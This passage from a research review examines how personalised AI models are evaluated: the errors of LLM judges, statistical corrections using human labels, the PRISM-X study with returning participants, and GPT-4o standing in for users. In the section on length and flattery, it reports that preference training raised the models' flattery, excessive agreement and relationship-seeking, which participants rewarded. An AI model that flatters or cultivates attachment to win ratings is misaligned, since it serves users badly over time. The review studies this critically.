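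Some studies report that judges outperform people on the most disputed items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the way items are selected can produce such a result. If researchers select only pairs on which two annotators disagreed, the annotators agree with each other on none of them. A coin flip would agree with each annotator half the time, so it would seem to predict each annotator's preferences better than the other annotator does.

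He and colleagues studied ratings of software, such as summaries of computer code, rather than preferences between chatbot answers. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating for content was 0.41–0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among the human raters was close to zero. The researchers then put a human rater in GPT-4-turbo's place and used only the other raters to decide which summaries were disputed. This rater's lead appeared about as large as GPT-4-turbo's.

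Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below a human rater measured the same way. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. A judge's accuracy on disputed pairs therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a person who had no part in selecting those pairs.

### Twenty-one annotators in two groups

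Small differences in accuracy can look like evidence for personalisation even when real people supplied the labels. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used 21 annotators from Reddit TLDR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to learn a list of 16 numbers for each annotator, divided the annotators into two groups using these lists, and trained a reward model for each group. The group models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for a model trained on the pooled data.

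Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the group models match people's preferences better, but they don't report confidence intervals or the number of comparisons they tested on. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 52.1% and 53.2% accuracy would require about 33,000 independent test pairs for each model. Detecting the difference between 52.1% and 52.7% would require about 120,000 for each. Fewer would be enough if both models judged the same pairs. For example, if exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of the pairs, about 13,000 pairs would be enough to detect the larger difference.

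The filtered dataset has 150,000 comparisons from 40 annotators, and the researchers kept 30% of their data for testing. Even if the 21 annotators had made all 150,000 comparisons, the test set would have held only 45,000 pairs. If each group's model was tested on its own members, those pairs were split between the two groups, so both groups could not have had 33,000.

The paper also doesn't state which annotators each model was tested on, and the meaning of the result depends on it. If each group's model was tested only on its own members, the average accuracy across both groups is between 52.7% and 53.2%, which can fairly be compared with the pooled model's 52.1% on everyone. But this wouldn't show that either group in particular gained, because the pooled model might also have scored 53.2% on the first group. If all three models were tested on all 21 annotators, both group models beat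 the pooled model on annotators who included the other group. Personalisation wouldn't explain that, and luck in training would be a more likely cause.

All three models were barely better than guessing, whereas the pooled model in Dong and colleagues' tests scored 64% on a different selection of annotators from the same dataset. Models that predict this poorly can't show much about whether the two groups want different summaries. Dividing the 21 annotators at random many times would show how often random groups produce a gain of the same size. Shashidhar and colleagues call their work preliminary.

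### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers can measure a judge's errors by asking people about a small random sample of the pairs. One method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves Fiedler's formula for the true win rate:

true = (measured + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The judge with a bias towards length had q₁ = 0.75 and q₀ = 0.55, and measured 60%. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.15/0.30 = 50%, the true value.

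In practice, q₁ and q₀ are estimated from the human sample, and dividing by 0.30 more than triples their errors. With 200 human labels, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 11 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Averaging the 200 labels without the judge would give a standard error of 3.5 points. For two evenly matched systems, the correction is more precise than the plain average only if the judge is more than about 85% accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also concludes that a corrected judge can be more precise than human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. In the *P-GenRM* tests, no judge of real users' preferences came close to 85% accuracy.

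*Prediction-powered inference* is safer with a weak judge. It starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on the labelled pairs)

Suppose people prefer A on 58% of the 200 labelled pairs. The judge picks A on 55% of these pairs but on only 53% of a much larger set, which suggests that the labelled sample slightly favours A by chance. With λ at 0.29, the estimate falls to 58 + 0.29 × (53 − 55), or 57.4%. A constant bias towards A raises both of the judge's averages equally, so it cancels out. The PPI++ version chooses λ from the data, so λ is close to zero when the judge adds no information.

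The method is safe, but a weak judge saves very little work. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how many human labels it can replace. If a test would need n* human labels without a judge, the number needed with one can't fall below

n* × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and people's judgements. In one of Kim's examples ρ² is 0.7, and 65 human labels with 2,000 machine ratings are as good as 200 human labels. For choices between two evenly matched answers, a ρ² of 0.7 requires accuracy of about 92%. A judge that is 65% accurate has a ρ² of about 0.09, so it can save at most 9% of the labels. Detecting the 60% win rate would take about 177 human labels instead of 194. At 75% accuracy the greatest possible saving is 25%, and at 85% it is 49%.

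Xu and Sun (2026) note in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. They suggest using the judge's predictions only where they are informative, while keeping all the human labels. This could help with preferences, because judges predict them more accurately on some pairs than on others. In the ChatGPT study, the trained model was 73% accurate overall but 89% accurate on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. Dropping the other pairs from the test would be a mistake, because it would then cover only clear-cut cases, and a system's advantage on those may not hold on the rest.

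### When human labels are scarce

Applying one correction for a judge's errors to every system needs fewer human labels than correcting each system separately, but it can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler shows this with biology questions that have known answers. One language model, Gemma 3, was 4.8 points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not include the true value.

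Each user type also needs its own labels, because a correction measured mostly on the majority will be wrong for a minority whose preferences the judge predicts less well. Kim calculates that collecting more labels for the groups where the judge is weak can reduce the total number of labels by up to about 13% when the judge's quality varies greatly between groups, and by about 2% when it varies less.

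Developers also need to choose the labelled pairs by a known rule. If they look at early results and then ask people only about the cases that seem interesting, standard corrections no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method for ranking models when earlier answers determine which models people compare next.

None of these methods makes up for a shortage of labels for each user type. If 200 human labels are split evenly across ten user types, each type has 20, and the standard error of its win rate is about 11.2 points. With unlimited predictions from a judge that is 65% accurate, prediction-powered inference would reduce that error to about 10.7 points.

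## What did tests with real people find, and can simulated users replace them?

The surest way to avoid a judge's errors is to ask the people a system is meant to serve. Researchers studying personalisation rarely do this, because the same participants must supply judgements for training and return later to try the result. For *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, researchers brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Training on human preferences clearly improved a model, but training on each person's own preferences brought little further improvement. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, simulating the participants.

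### The PRISM data

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the original ratings in late 2023, as described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Participants first described their background, their values and the instructions they would give an AI model. Then they held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. They wrote their own opening prompts and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. They rated 68,371 answers from 21 language models, or about 46 answers per participant.

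The conversations suit research on personalisation because they cover subjects on which people disagree. But all the participants spoke English, and most were White and well educated. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings, which probably left less room for the answers to differ in other ways.

The survey suggests that people disagree much more about whether an AI model should reflect their values than about whether its answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. Nearly everyone wanted those three qualities, and their average importance was between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average importance of reflecting the participant's values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

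### Four models, compared blind

The 530 people who returned in September 2025 were born in 52 countries, though 42% of them came from the UK or the US. Each person compared four models.

| Model | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Generic | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it |
| Prompted | Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and a description of the participant in its prompt |
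| Pooled | The generic model, trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings |
| Individual | The generic model, trained on the same ratings with P-DPO, which learns a vector for each person |

For half the participants, the description in the prompt gave only facts such as age, gender and employment. For the others, it also included GPT-4o's summary of what they had liked and disliked in PRISM. The individual model used a version of P-DPO that builds each person's vector from ten shared ones, much as PAL builds an ideal point from prototypes.

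Participants wrote an opening prompt and picked their favourite of the four models' answers. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this four times, once for each kind of PRISM conversation and once for emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. The models' labels and positions changed each time, so participants didn't know which was which.

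### A lead of 1.46 points

Participants chose the individual model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. The models ranked in the same order when participants rated them after the full conversation. The individual model scored 5.78 points higher than the generic model, the pooled model 4.33 points higher and the prompted model 3.61 points lower. Pooled training therefore accounts for three quarters of the individual model's lead over the generic one. Personalisation could have added at most the remaining 1.46 points.

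The next table compares the individual and pooled models on eight measures. The p-values are for the difference between these two models, and the researchers corrected them for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Individual, compared with generic | Pooled, compared with generic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 1.46 times as often | 1.31 times as often | 0.054 |
| Ranked first after the conversation | 1.70 times as often | 1.60 times as often | 0.31 |
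| Full ranking of the four models | 1.40 times the odds | 1.30 times the odds | 0.075 |
| Rating of the conversation | +5.8 points | +4.3 points | 0.035 |
| How engaging it was | +7.7 points | +5.9 points | 0.018 |
| How personalised it seemed | +7.0 points | +5.5 points | 0.040 |
| Weekly price | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0.052 |
| Model the participant replied to first | 1.14 times as often | 1.06 times as often | 0.36 |

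The individual model is ahead in every row, but the rows are not independent evidence because they come from the same people and mostly the same conversations. Only the three slider ratings differ significantly between the two models at the 5% level, and a slider can record a preference too slight to change anyone's ranking. Based on the full rankings, a participant would place the individual model above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% interval 49–53%). The prices are also weaker evidence than real purchases because no subscriptions were on offer.

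The 1.46-point lead depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. About 7% of conversations included an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had the most. A failure on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. The individual model's lead was 4.0 points without any adjustment and 1.46 after a statistical adjustment for failures. It was 0.9 when the researchers instead dropped the affected conversations, 0.7 when they dropped every comparison in which any model had failed, and 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had seen a failure. These last three leads have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so none is clearly different from zero. The lead in first choices changed little when the researchers dropped the affected comparisons or participants.

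The main analysis has a standard error of 0.68, so an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.8 points. The results are therefore good evidence that this kind of personalisation does not have a large average benefit, but weak evidence that it has a small one.

An average could also hide a benefit for particular people. If the individual model gained 7 points among a fifth of the participants and nothing among the rest, the average gain would be 1.4 points. The paper gives separate results for each conversation topic but not for each type of user, so it can't show whether some types gained more than others.

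### Length and flattery

Both trained models wrote longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants chose the pooled model's first answer 1.02 times as often as the generic model's, and the individual model's 1.14 times as often. Length could therefore explain nearly all of the pooled model's advantage on first answers.

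Participants chose the individual model's first answer about 1.12 times as often as the pooled model's, both before and after adjusting for length. Length can't explain this gap, because the two models' first answers were equally long. In the final ratings, adjusting for length cut the individual model's lead from 1.5 points to 0.7. That adjustment may overcorrect, however, because people talk longer with a model they like, and longer conversations contain more text.

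The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the models' behaviour from 1 to 10. Training raised flattery and excessive agreement by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63, and specific, tailored detail by 0.46. Participants rated conversations higher when they had more of each trait. With length held constant, an extra point for detail was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for flattery and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

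Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how much each trait might matter. On average, the two trained models scored 6.9 points higher than the other two. Detail would account for about 2.2 of those points, length for 1.9, flattery for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These estimates treat correlations as effects, and only an experiment that varied each trait separately could confirm them. Flattery and relationship-seeking together would explain about a quarter of the gain from training. That is still concerning because people may reward such behaviour in a short test even if it serves them badly over months of use.

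The individual model had the highest scores for flattery, relationship-seeking and detail. But the researchers tested only the difference between trained and untrained models, so their analysis doesn't show whether these traits explain its lead over the pooled model.

### Why personal data added so little

Each person may have provided too little data, about 46 ratings from a handful of conversations. The researchers could have tested this by training on different amounts of data from each person, but they used only one amount.

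The 8-billion-parameter model may also have been too small to turn a person's vector into noticeably different answers. The experiment can't test this either, because both trained models were the same size. The only larger model was the 70-billion-parameter version of the prompted model. Participants rated it 6 points lower than the smaller version, but that is weak evidence about the effect of training a larger model.

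A third possibility is that people's preferences differ less than supporters of personalisation suppose. The PRISM survey fits this, since nearly everyone wanted accurate and helpful answers. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly, because different people ask about different subjects and the model can learn what people who ask about each subject tend to like. If so, a person's prompt already contains much of the information their vector would add.

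Changes in taste over the two years are a less likely explanation. When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that these still represented their preferences. This is only indirect evidence, because Kirk and colleagues found that people's stated preferences were weakly related to how they judged actual conversations.

The study would have been much more informative if the researchers had also given some participants a model with another person's vector. If those participants had liked it as much as the model with their own vector, the 1.46 points would have had nothing to do with personal preferences. The individual and pooled models came from separate training runs with different loss functions, so one could be slightly better for everyone. Another useful comparison would have been a model with the generic vector that P-DPO learns for unknown users.

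### Personal details in the prompt

The prompted model did worst, even though commercial assistants commonly personalise answers by adding information about the user to the prompt. Much of its poor result was due to its short answers. With length held constant, participants picked its first answer about as often as the generic model's, though they still rated its conversations 2 points lower. The researchers used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, so a leading commercial model might do better. But the study of people's own ChatGPT histories also found that participants preferred ordinary answers to personalised ones more often than not.

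Participants also rated the acceptability of the methods on a 100-point scale. They gave an average of 74 to learning from their written instructions or ratings, and 53 to methods that draw on information such as their demographics, chat history, psychological traits or facial expressions.

### GPT-4o in place of the participants

To simulate each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, self-description and instructions for an AI model. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

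The researchers used *Kendall's τ* to measure how closely two rankings agreed. Four models form six pairs. τ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. If two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

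For comparison, the researchers also checked each participant's ranking against the order implied by their ratings. This measure of *human self-consistency* shows how much an answer depends on the form of the question, but not whether people would give the same answer on another day.

| | Person's own ratings | GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
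| Average τ with the person's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Same favourite (guessing gives 25%) | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The simulated users reproduced the overall results almost exactly but were poor at predicting individuals. Going by the published win rates, using the overall ranking (individual, pooled, generic, prompted) for every participant would give a τ of about 0.18 and identify the right favourite about 31% of the time. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher after reading the person's profile and all four conversations, and its τ was lower when it held its own conversations. The fixed ranking has the advantage of hindsight because it uses the real participants' results, but it contains no information about any individual.

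The overall ranking probably came out right because GPT-4o and the participants favoured longer, more detailed and more flattering answers to a similar degree. These general preferences are enough to tell a trained model from an untrained one, but not to tell whether an answer suits one person better than another.

### Why small gains are hardest to simulate

A correlation of 0.99 between simulated and real results doesn't prove that a simulation can be trusted, because with four models it mostly reflects the large gaps between them. The real participants' rankings imply that the individual model would come first 31% of the time, the pooled model 30%, the generic model 22% and the prompted model 17%. Swapping the first two figures gives the wrong winner, but the correlation with the original list is still 0.99.

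This mistake occurred in the experiment. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the individual one, which would have led a developer to conclude that personalisation made the model slightly worse. When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead, it ranked the two models correctly, even though it was worse at predicting individuals.

Even if the simulated users' errors were random, the measured lead would be only the true lead multiplied by τ, which makes a small gain very hard to detect. If people prefer the individual model 51% of the time, detecting its lead takes about 19,600 error-free comparisons. With a τ of 0.22, the measured win rate falls to 50.2%, and detecting the lead takes about 400,000 comparisons. With a τ of 0.11, it takes about 1.6 million. These figures are probably optimistic because they assume that GPT-4o is as accurate on the two most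 similar models as on the others.

Some of GPT-4o's errors came from position bias. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time. Real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, which stops this bias from favouring any one model, but many of GPT-4o's verdicts still depend on position rather than preference.

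Simulated users also behave differently from real people in conversation. The simulated users, played by GPT-4o, tended to raise familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also asked about abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. The simulated users wrote polished messages, repeated details from their profiles and often praised the assistant. In response, the models gave them more flattering, specific and opinionated answers than they gave real people.

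The difference grew as the conversations went on. With real people, a more flattering message from either side tended to be followed by more flattery from the other. When GPT-4o became more flattering, the models simulating users became less so on the next turn. A developer who relied on simulated conversations could therefore miss how flattery escalates with real users.

### Do other simulations do better?

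Simulated and real users can also disagree on overall results. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared their choices in 78 design tasks. The two groups had the same favourite in 53% of the tasks, and their choices were distributed differently in 44%. The simulated choices were usually spread more evenly across the options, so they made people look less decided than they were.

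*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of methods that infer someone's preferred writing style. The researchers ran the test with GPT-4o as the user and then with people, and the results differed widely, partly because people often settled for text that was good enough. The researchers suspect that their experimental design made the gap larger.

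Newer simulations may be more accurate. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that reported accuracy has improved as models have become better at reasoning and able to take in more text. *PRISM-X* tested only a simple method, which gave a short profile to a model that was already old when the paper appeared, so its results shouldn't be taken as a limit on what current models could do with a long record of someone's choices. But a better simulator would still need to be checked against individual people, because even a poor one reproduced the overall ranking almost perfectly.

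### Ten comparisons for one answer

Personalisation did much better in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025). Their method, UserAlign, generates 20 answers to one question, or 40 images for one request. The user then compares pairs until the method can pick out their favourite. It doesn't try to predict what the user will like in future conversations.

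Like the reward-feature model, UserAlign scores answers with a weighted sum of features. When a user prefers one answer to another, such as a spicy vegetable curry to a mild steak, it rules out every set of weights that would score the rejected answer higher. The user then compares the best answer so far with the one that could still beat it by the most. The search is fast because it treats every choice as correct, but one careless choice can rule out the user's true preferences.

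Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people recruited online. Half followed their own tastes, and half played an assigned persona. At the end, participants compared the selected answer or image with one the model had produced without any information about them. The table shows how often they preferred the selected one. The column for random pairs shows results for a simpler method that asks the same number of questions but picks the pairs at random.

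| Task | Whose taste | UserAlign | Random pairs | Answer picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 10 comparisons | Their own | 86% | 77% | 44% |
| Food, 10 comparisons | Assigned persona | 89% | 78% | 44% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | Their own | 82% | 79% | 42% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | Assigned persona | 90% | 82% | 47% |

The results for people's own tastes are better evidence about personalisation, because participants who played a persona judged whether an answer matched a short description, which is closer to what a simulated user does. UserAlign's win rates were higher with personas on both tasks, but the differences are within the margin of error. Its advantage over random pairs is also uncertain when people followed their own tastes, since the gaps of 9 and 3 points have standard errors of about 5 points. The large benefit over the ordinary answer is clear with either method.

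This success is compatible with the small gain in *PRISM-X* because the tasks are so different. UserAlign users had just compared answers to the same question, and many had probably already seen and chosen the answer that won. The *PRISM-X* model had to apply ratings from two years earlier to new prompts. UserAlign also chose from a varied set of answers, half of which Pădurean and colleagues wrote to suit different interests. They didn't compare its choices with an answer chosen from everyone's pooled preferences. The dinner suggestion that most people like best might also beat the ordinary one easily, so some of the benefit could come from choosing a generally better answer.

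The method is practical only when one answer matters enough to justify making ten comparisons, such as when choosing a logo, and not for every question someone asks a chatbot. UserAlign starts afresh with each question, and Pădurean and colleagues suggest using a person's earlier choices to reduce the number of comparisons. That would bring back the problem of predicting new preferences from old ones, which *PRISM-X* tested.

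The study's results can also be compared directly with simulated users, because Pădurean and colleagues had run the same tasks with GPT-4o mini playing personas. With random pairs, simulated users preferred the selected food answer 89% of the time after ten comparisons, while real people preferred it 77–78% of the time. For images after 20 comparisons, the figures were 77% for simulated users and 79–82% for real people. The simulation therefore overestimated the benefit by more than 10 points for food and slightly underestimated it for images.
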